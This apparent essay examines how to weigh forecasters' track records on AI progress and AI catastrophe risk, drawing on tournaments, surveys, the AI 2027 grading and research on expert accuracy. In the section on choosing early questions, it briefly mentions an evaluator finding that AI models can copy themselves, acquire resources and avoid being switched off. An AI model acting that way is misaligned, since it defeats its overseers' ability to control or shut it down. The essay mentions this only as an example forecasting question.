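The benchmark forecasts were good, with some luck. OpenAI's o3 model came out while people were still answering and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final result before the release and around 10% too high afterwards. The 40% forecast was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out.

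Respondents' largest error was on revenue. Many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before. Epoch AI notes that the $4.7 billion starting point was also out of date, and that $6.4 billion would have been closer. But tripling $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, which is close to the 80% expected, but only 58% did on revenue.

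The survey also included the closest thing so far to scored forecasts of danger. OpenAI rates its own models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The question on persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. The outcomes are OpenAI's own judgments about what its models could do, and none involved a catastrophe.

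Epoch AI found no significant difference in forecasting accuracy between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better on the benchmarks.

### The expert panel and the AI researchers

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger exercise in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public. Superforecasters also take part, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* sets out a three-year plan. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the panel could eventually produce long individual track records, but so far the outcomes of only a few of its forecasts are known.

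Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collected several scored predictions in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, his forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, and AI scored 53% a year early. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July.

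METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task (in human working time) that a model can complete 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

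The same survey shows a change in which group expects faster AI progress. In 2022 superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The people surveyed may not be the same as in 2022, but a newcomer who learned from the tournament that superforecasters underestimate how fast AI will progress would now be correcting for a gap that has closed or reversed.

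The largest single error was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a December 2024 survey of AI researchers. Todd reports that the survey's median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize), was about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, some 28 years sooner, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

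In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

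### The AI 2027 scenario and other bold predictions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. It makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, graded the predictions for 2025. For each one they estimated a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

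The 65% figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction has a pace of 84%. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion against roughly $20 billion. Todd, citing a later update, puts the pace at 70% to 90% and adds that the scenario was the authors' single most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't show that those dates were too early.

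AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions, reaches a very different verdict on bold forecasts. By early September 2026, it had graded five. The prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

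The table sets the results side by side. "Too slow" means that a group expected less progress than occurred.

| Group | What AI can do | Revenue, use and other effects | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Much too slow in 2022 | Too slow on revenue | Forecasting Research Institute; Todd |
| Domain experts | Too slow in 2022, by less | Too slow on use at work; right about GDP and jobs | Forecasting Research Institute; Todd |
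| AI researchers, December 2024 | Far too slow on mathematics | No scores | Todd |
| Respondents to the 2025 survey | Close on most benchmarks | Revenue forecast about half the outcome; public concern overestimated | Epoch AI |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | Too fast overall | Revenue slightly low; company valuation too early | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | No scores | Todd |
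| General public | Among the slowest | No scores | Todd |

### How far to trust these scores

The low forecasts largely share one cause, so their number overstates the evidence that people who expect fast progress are better forecasters of AI. AI progress sped up around 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. It did last, so forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. Epoch AI similarly notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability.

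The strength of the evidence from the tournament's four AI outcomes depends on how independent they are. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three outcomes are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If all four were really one event, "AI moved fast", only one ratio would count, or about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between, and I see no reason to put it near 65.

 

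Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. If the errors on $n$ questions have a correlation of $c$ with one another, the questions are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent ones for measuring a forecaster's lean. With a correlation of 0.8, four questions are worth 1.2 and a hundred are worth 1.25. A second exercise from the same years may even repeat the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites benchmark forecasts that Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. One of those benchmarks was MATH, which was also in the tournament.

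Whether it helps to assume faster progress than experts predict also depends on the period. In 2016, AI Impacts' founder Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. When Alexander graded their median dates, six milestones had come later than expected and six earlier, so predicting earlier dates would not have improved accuracy on balance. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly different researchers. This time, nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later. ChatGPT achieved five of them three months after the survey closed, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

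Alexander suspects that many respondents name a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. Forecasts made this way will be accurate only if the survey happens to be run at the right time. The order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to reach the milestones also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, and correcting for overall speed would not fix that.

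Graders can also bias the result by choosing which forecasts to score. In October, Todd scored several predictions for the end of 2026. Before a deadline, a forecast of a rising quantity can be proved too low but not too high, so early scoring favours the verdict "too slow". His own forecast of $225 billion in AI company revenue by the end of the year may prove too high, but it was still open in October. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias, because it selects the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme, and counts anything that misses its date as a failure. It would count a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's rule of six to 18 months would make it a near-success.

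Almost all of the scored AI questions are about how fast something will grow, and very few are about the effects of that growth. The forecasts of GDP and employment give reason not to treat predicting the two as one skill, since anyone who expected rapid progress to transform the economy by 2026 correctly predicted the progress but overestimated its economic effect.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

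## Judging whether a good short-run record bears on catastrophe

The tournament's organisers also found that the people who did best on the 38 resolved questions were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute split participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

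So these records give a newcomer no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried. The correlation is between people's short-run accuracy and how high their risk estimates are. Nobody knows how accurate those estimates are, so the correlation can't show whether short-run skill is useful for judging long-run risk.

Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 5%. Four people with good records say 3%, 4%, 6% and 7%, and four with poor records say 1%, 2%, 8% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so having a good record is uncorrelated with giving a high estimate. But the average squared error is 2.5 squared percentage points in the first group and 12.5 in the second, so skill has carried over to the long-run question despite the zero correlation.

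If short-run accuracy carries over to forecasts of catastrophe, it should correlate with those forecasts when most participants are wrong in the same direction. For example, if the right answer were 20% and the typical participant said 2%, the forecasters with better short-run records should be closer to 20%, and so give higher estimates than the rest. The lack of a correlation is therefore some evidence against a large shared error combined with strong carry-over, though it doesn't show which of the two is missing.

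This evidence is weak because the tournament could easily have overlooked a real correlation. The organisers recruited people for their expertise or their forecasting skill, so participants probably differ less in skill than the general public does. Luck also has a large effect on a score from 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose the correlation between skill and worry is 0.4 in the general public, participants vary half as much in skill as the public, and half of the variation in their scores is luck. The correlation in the tournament would then be

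$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1-0.4^2+(0.4\times 0.5)^2}}\times\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.15$$

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament would have missed this one about half the time.

A newcomer who trusts "people with good records" will also get a different answer depending on which of them they ask. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere notes that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects AI to bring more dramatic change than the tournament's forecasters did.

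### How far skill carries over to other dates and subjects

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, tested the same people at different time horizons and on different subjects. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years and that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* adds that each expert answered about 17 questions on each of four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it. Short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and long-term ones usually three to five.

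Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. Discrimination measures whether someone gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who always states the historical average can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. The table converts Tetlock's scores into plainer units. The non-experts were professionals from other fields.

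| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Neither the longer horizon nor the lack of specialist knowledge changed accuracy much. But the experts had little accuracy to lose, since they barely beat someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

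These are group averages, but a newcomer choosing an adviser needs to know whether the same individuals keep doing well, and to some extent they do. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and outside their own field. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, likewise describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, meaning people with accurate records tend to stay accurate.

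A good record is much less useful if skill has to carry over in several ways at once. Suppose short-run skill has a correlation of 0.5 with long-run skill. Choosing the top tenth of forecasters by short-run record would then gain 1.755 × 0.5, or 0.88 standard deviations of long-run accuracy. If the record also comes from a different subject, and skill in the two subjects has a correlation of 0.4, the combined correlation might be about 0.2 and the gain 0.35. Using a geopolitical record to judge AI catastrophe requires skill to carry over in both these ways and also from ordinary events to an unprecedented one, and nobody has measured how well it does the latter.

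Skill at one forecasting task also may not carry over to another. The better forecasters in Tetlock's study were "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, and the worse ones were "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. In one exercise, Tetlock split a simple question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. After correcting their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Estimates of AI catastrophe often come from working through scenarios, so the people with the best records on ordinary questions may have no advantage in making them.

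### Forecasts that took decades to score

Forecasts three to five years ahead still cover a much shorter span than forecasts for 2100. Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little, because most of the forecasts were vague, gave no probabilities or had no simple method to compare them with. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) provide some of the missing evidence in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which borders would change.

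Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other participants. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Experts on borders had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the rest. Errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast over time on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. Expert knowledge can therefore still improve forecasts 25 years ahead, but only in some subjects, and an outsider could hardly have guessed which.

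The proliferation result depends on only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose subjects that move slowly, unlike AI, to give forecasters a fair chance.

The study's closest parallel to AI catastrophe is a set of 1997 forecasts about whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average estimates.

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Other participants |
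|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war happened in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better score, about 0.01 against 0.06. But the groups agree on the two longer periods, so knowing who did better on the first two periods doesn't change the estimate for the longer ones. According to the paper, if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, so a single event would have reversed the ranking.

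Sempere describes the same problem with rare catastrophes generally. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year takes 50 years on average to occur, and there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one. In that case, a forecaster who always said 0% scores better than one who correctly said 2%. Forecasters may even learn from short-run tournaments that "things will change more slowly than you think", and they can't find out that this habit is bad for long-run questions until those questions resolve. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it punishes dismissive forecasts more. If the catastrophe happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets a penalty of 6.9 and a forecast of 2% gets 3.9, whereas their Brier scores are almost the same.

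In the same study, averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy more as the horizon lengthened, and most at 25 years. At that horizon, a plain average was slightly more accurate than a more sophisticated method that had beaten it at 5 and 10 years. The authors suggest that disagreement among forecasts made 25 years ahead is mostly random error, which averaging removes.

Pooling works less well if everyone learns from the same few people. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist could see everyone's record at predicting tosses and averaged the beliefs of those with the best records. Under plausible conditions, the community ended up less accurate than one whose members relied only on their own tosses, because people settled too early on the opinions of a few. This happened even though the records were complete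 and about exactly the right question.

### Separating the arrival of powerful AI from its danger

Most estimates of AI catastrophe combine two judgments. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{arrival}) \times P(\text{catastrophe if it arrives})$$

where "arrival" means that very capable AI exists by the date in question. Scores on benchmarks and mathematics problems are mainly evidence about the first factor.

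A sceptic might put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the chance that very capable AI arrives by then at 50%, which implies a 0.24% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. If rapid progress made the sceptic certain of its arrival, their estimate of catastrophe would double, but only to 0.24%, still about 80 times lower than a worried expert's 20%.

The real sceptics had even less room to revise their estimates. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* is an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director about the 2023 exercise that produced the 20% and 0.12% figures. The exercise defined powerful AI as systems that outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave such systems a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the worried group 88%.

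| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Implied chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 0.13% | 23% |

Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous powerful AI would be. If it arrived tomorrow, the sceptics would only have to raise their risk estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%.

Speed may still affect the second factor. The same people also considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including AI killing at least half of humanity and a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. So most of the sceptics' risk lies after 2100. If the events they expect over ten centuries happened in one, a large part of that 30% would move into this century. A benchmark score from 2025 is weak evidence about how fast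 things will go after powerful AI arrives.

The experts surveyed in 2026 also thought speed mattered, since their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. Multiplying the sceptics' 0.12% by five gives 0.6%, so someone can accept that speed matters that much and still be very far from 20%.

### Whether superforecasters should lose weight for underestimating AI

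Some people who work on AI risk think that a newcomer should mostly ignore superforecasters on it. They argue that a track record justifies deference only in the field where someone earned it, and that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. They attribute these errors to a habit of expecting the future to look normal, which would also affect estimates of risk. In their view, a superforecaster who reasons that new technologies rarely cause extinction is treating AI as an ordinary technology, when it might be more like the arrival of a smarter species.

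The reply is that how fast AI advances and how dangerous it becomes are different questions. The danger from powerful AI depends on regulation, on how companies and armies use it, and on whether safety methods work, and no group has a record on all of these. The critics also use their own view of AI to choose the right comparison, so people who don't share that view have less reason to accept the conclusion. The forecasts of GDP and jobs also showed that being right about fast progress doesn't guarantee being right about its effects.

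I think the reply is mostly right but goes too far if it gives the record no weight at all. A rough calculation shows how much the record might matter. Suppose a newcomer begins with equal trust in the superforecasters and the experts, and treats the tournament's AI results as 10 to 1 evidence for the experts' view of progress. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that whichever side is right about progress is right about danger for the same reason, and that otherwise the record says nothing about danger. The newcomer's confidence that the experts are right about danger should then be

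$$0.3 \times \frac{10}{11} + 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 62\%$$

For the 2023 camps, moving from equal weights to 62% on the worried side raises the weighted average forecast from about 10% to about 12.5%. More evidence about progress hardly changes this. Even evidence of 65 to 1 would raise the newcomer's confidence only to 65%, because the newcomer gives just a 30% chance that short-run accuracy is linked to accuracy about catastrophe. Someone who thinks the link is 80% likely would reach 83% from the same 10 to 1 evidence. The two sides mainly disagree about the strength of that link, and further benchmark results can't settle that disagreement.

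### AI forecasting systems

A newcomer can now also consult AI systems built for forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The best are specialised systems from startups such as FutureSearch and Mantic. General models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

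These systems have excellent records, but their skill hasn't carried over well to forecasting AI itself. Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI seems to have solved one by September.

They also have trouble with the kind of question the second factor requires. "How likely is catastrophe if powerful AI arrives?" is a conditional question, meaning it asks for the chance of one thing if another happens. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, and expected gradual improvement.

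A newcomer deciding what to do, and not just what to believe, needs more than a correct conditional forecast. Strict AI laws might be more common in futures where AI has already proved dangerous, so such a forecast could show a higher risk in futures with strict laws even if the laws reduce it. The newcomer needs a causal forecast, which compares futures that differ only in the laws. No one can observe both futures, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Good results there would show that a system can answer causal questions, but not that it can answer them about AI catastrophe.

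### Choosing early questions that bear on catastrophe

Short-run records would be more useful if the questions people can score were more closely related to the risk they care about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters, asking each for events that would significantly change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen.

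The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects the answer to change their estimate. An event that would be alarming but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. Karger gives an example from the 2023 exercise, where he puts the sceptics' estimate of the risk at 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030. Since their possible future estimates have to average out to their current one, the estimate after no such finding must be

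$$\frac{0.1\% - 0.01 \times 1\%}{0.99} \approx 0.091\%$$

Their estimate has a 1% chance of rising by 0.9 points and a 99% chance of falling by about 0.009 points, so the expected size of the change, in either direction, is about 0.018 points. If they had given the finding a 10% chance, the expected size would have been ten times as large.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The table gives each question's value as a share of the most any question could provide.

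| Question | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away assets, votes or freedoms from many people (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% |
| Best of the popular questions | 0.28% |
| Popular question on AI matching human intelligence | 0.14% |

The low value of the last question fits the two-factor split, because learning that powerful AI has arrived tells these forecasters little about how dangerous it is. Revenue scored higher than any of the popular questions, so the recent errors in forecasting AI companies' revenue are more relevant to risk than they might seem. Questions about actual harm also ranked near the top for forecasters and experts, but the experts gave more value to questions about whether developers had aligned AI.

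Only eight people rated most of the questions, and they were predicting their own reactions. The researchers suggest that a follow-up study could check, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether people change their minds as they predicted. Even the best questions were far from the maximum. Karger describes a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two sides in the 2023 exercise, and the best short-run question would have narrowed it by only about one point in expectation.

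A question that is informative about risk helps to rank advisers only if their forecasts differ. If a worried expert and a sceptic both give an event a 30% chance, its outcome doesn't help you decide which of them to trust, even if it would change both of their minds about extinction. If the expert says 50% and the sceptic says 10%, the outcome favours the expert by 5 to 1 if the event happens and the sceptic by 1.8 to 1 if it doesn't. Questions about harm have a further problem, which Sempere points out for forecasts of risk in general. A high forecast may lead people to prevent the harm, and the forecaster who gave the useful warning then gets the worse score.

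## Judging advisers by seniority, credentials and reputation

An adviser's job title, degrees and citations are the easiest proxies for accuracy to use, because a newcomer can look them up in a minute. Researchers have compared these proxies with scored forecasts and found that most are barely related to accuracy.

The fullest evidence comes from Atanasov and Himmelstein, who gathered 89 correlations from 16 manuscripts on what accurate forecasters have in common. Those studies used different questions, participants and scoring methods, which makes their results hard to compare, so they also tested how well many traits predicted accuracy in a single dataset of 515 people who forecast on their own in the Good Judgment Project. When they split each person's questions into two random halves, accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other.

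The table gives these validities, ignoring sign, and two figures calculated from them. One is the expected gain from choosing the top tenth on the proxy, which is 1.755 times the validity. The other is the chance that, of two randomly chosen advisers, the one who ranks higher on the proxy is more accurate. If proxy and accuracy both follow a normal distribution, that chance is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. The citation figures come from two other studies in the review and use the h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

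| Proxy | Validity | Gain from the top tenth, in standard deviations | Chance of picking the better of two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions from the same seasons | 0.74 | 1.30 | 77% |
| Accuracy in the previous season | about 0.45 | 0.79 | 65% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 0.47 | 59% |
| Citation index | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.26 | 50% to 55% |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 0.18 | 53% |
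| Advanced degree | 0.01 | about 0 | 50% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0 | 50% |

If two advisers' errors are independent, following one of them can beat averaging their estimates only when the newcomer picks the better adviser more than 75% of the time. Only the first row exceeds 75%.

People's ratings of their own expertise did not predict their accuracy, even though the ratings were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.97 between one half of the questions and the other. The tournament also failed to confirm Tetlock's finding that "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs". People who described themselves as foxes did only slightly better, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

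The more useful traits are harder to observe, so a newcomer has to rely on those in the bottom half of the table. AI experts don't usually publish their scores on reasoning tests. Forecasters who revised their estimates often and in small steps were more accurate (validities of 0.32 and 0.45), but few AI experts seem to have published the dated series of estimates needed to check this.

### Fame

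Fame may be worse than useless as a guide to choosing advisers. In Tetlock's study of political experts, overconfidence had a correlation of 0.33 with fame, measured by how often participants said they advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and gave media interviews. The correlation was 0.26 when fame was measured by media mentions instead.

CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports the result as "The more famous the experts, the worse they performed". The correlation of 0.33 doesn't quite show that, because it is between fame and overconfidence. Overconfident experts are poorly calibrated, but they may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A newcomer therefore can't use 0.33 as a measure of how much more accurate obscure experts are.

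Overconfidence and fame probably reinforce each other. Tetlock (2005) suggests in *Expert Political Judgment* that overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that an expert who wants a lot of media attention shouldn't be diffident.

Journalists' choice of whom to interview distorts the sample of opinions that a newcomer hears. Suppose that 20 out of 100 experts hold extreme views on AI risk, in either direction, and that journalists interview each of them four times as often as each of the other 80. Half of all interviews will then be with those 20 experts. A newcomer who averages the estimates in the news is using a sample that journalists chose for reasons other than accuracy. Surveys are a better source, although they also have selection problems.

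Tetlock also wrote, in a passage that Marquette University Law School quotes, that it hardly mattered whether participants had doctorates, policy experience, many years in their field or access to classified information. The finding about classified information is relevant to AI company leaders, because the main reason to defer to them is that they see unreleased models. Such access probably helps them predict what AI will do in the next year, and their forecasts of AI progress have held up fairly well. But the political experts with classified information had no clear advantage in forecasting events that depended on many other people's decisions.

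### Status and accuracy among scientists

Political experts might be an unusually bad group, and status might be a better guide to accuracy in science. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. In each of six workshops, participants rated one another's expertise from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions about their field, discussed the answers and answered again.

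Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most had met only through a one-minute introduction. The ratings also rose with years of experience. But the correlation between status and accuracy in the final answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the workshops, where a positive number means that high-status people were more accurate. None of the six correlations was statistically significant.

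Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but their data are consistent with a modest link. In a group of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a single workshop would usually fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2. The average of the six correlations, weighted by group size, is 0.18, just short of significance. At that correlation, choosing advisers from the top tenth by status would improve expected performance by 0.32 standard deviations, much less than people expect from the most respected expert in a room.

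The workshops' averages did well. In five of the six, the group's average after discussion was at least about as accurate as the best-regarded member. (The comparison flatters the groups a little, because it uses that member's answers from before the discussion.)

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found much the same among academics. They asked experts and nonexperts to forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment, which used different payments and psychological nudges to get people to work harder at a task. The experts' accuracy did not correlate with their citations, academic rank, field or experience with the setting. The experts forecast more accurately than the nonexperts but were no better at ranking the 15 versions from least to most effective. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts, so a newcomer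 would have done much better by averaging their forecasts than by picking the most eminent expert.

Closeness to a subject can even bias judgment. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), researchers forecast whether other teams could repeat published results. They gave at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of forecasts about their own research area, compared with 51% elsewhere. Their scores were about 17% worse in their own area, although that difference could be due to chance.

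### When experience produces good judgment

Experience improves judgment only under certain conditions, so these results need not be puzzling. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out two. The environment must be regular enough that cues people can notice reliably predict what happens next, and people must have long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. They see many infants and soon learn which ones were ill, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before it shows up in a blood test. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Kahneman and Klein say long-term political forecasters fail it too, and treat such forecasting as close to impossible. That seems slightly too strong, since experts on nuclear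 proliferation outperformed others over 25 years.

A person can be skilled at one part of a job and have no skill at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts and bad at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman suspects that fractionated expertise contributes to overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and then feel equally sure about long-term ones.

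Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions kept coming true. Feedback on AI risk could also mislead, since each year without a catastrophe may feel like confirmation to a sceptic, although it is very weak evidence.

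### Which judgments about AI get feedback

AI experts make many kinds of judgment, and these differ greatly in how well they meet the two conditions.

| Judgment | How regular the environment is | When feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change to the training process improve the model? | Fairly regular, though methods change quickly | Hours to weeks |
| Will this safeguard stop people from misusing the model? | Partly regular, because attackers adapt | Days to months |
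| Will safety methods that work now still work on far more capable models? | Unknown | Only once such models exist |
| Will companies and governments contain a dangerous system in time? | Barely regular, with few comparable cases | Possibly never |

A senior engineer's opinion deserves extra weight on the first question and some on the second. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on all four questions, and most of the disagreement about AI risk seems to concern the last two.

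Engineering experience might add little to an adviser's accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an adviser's estimate is the product of three probabilities: that a safety method fails, that a company deploys the system anyway, and that society doesn't stop the resulting harm. Suppose also that the errors in the three are independent and equally large when measured as ratios. If experience halves the typical error in the first probability but doesn't change the others, the total error variance falls from 3 units to 2.25, which makes the typical error in the final estimate only 13% smaller.

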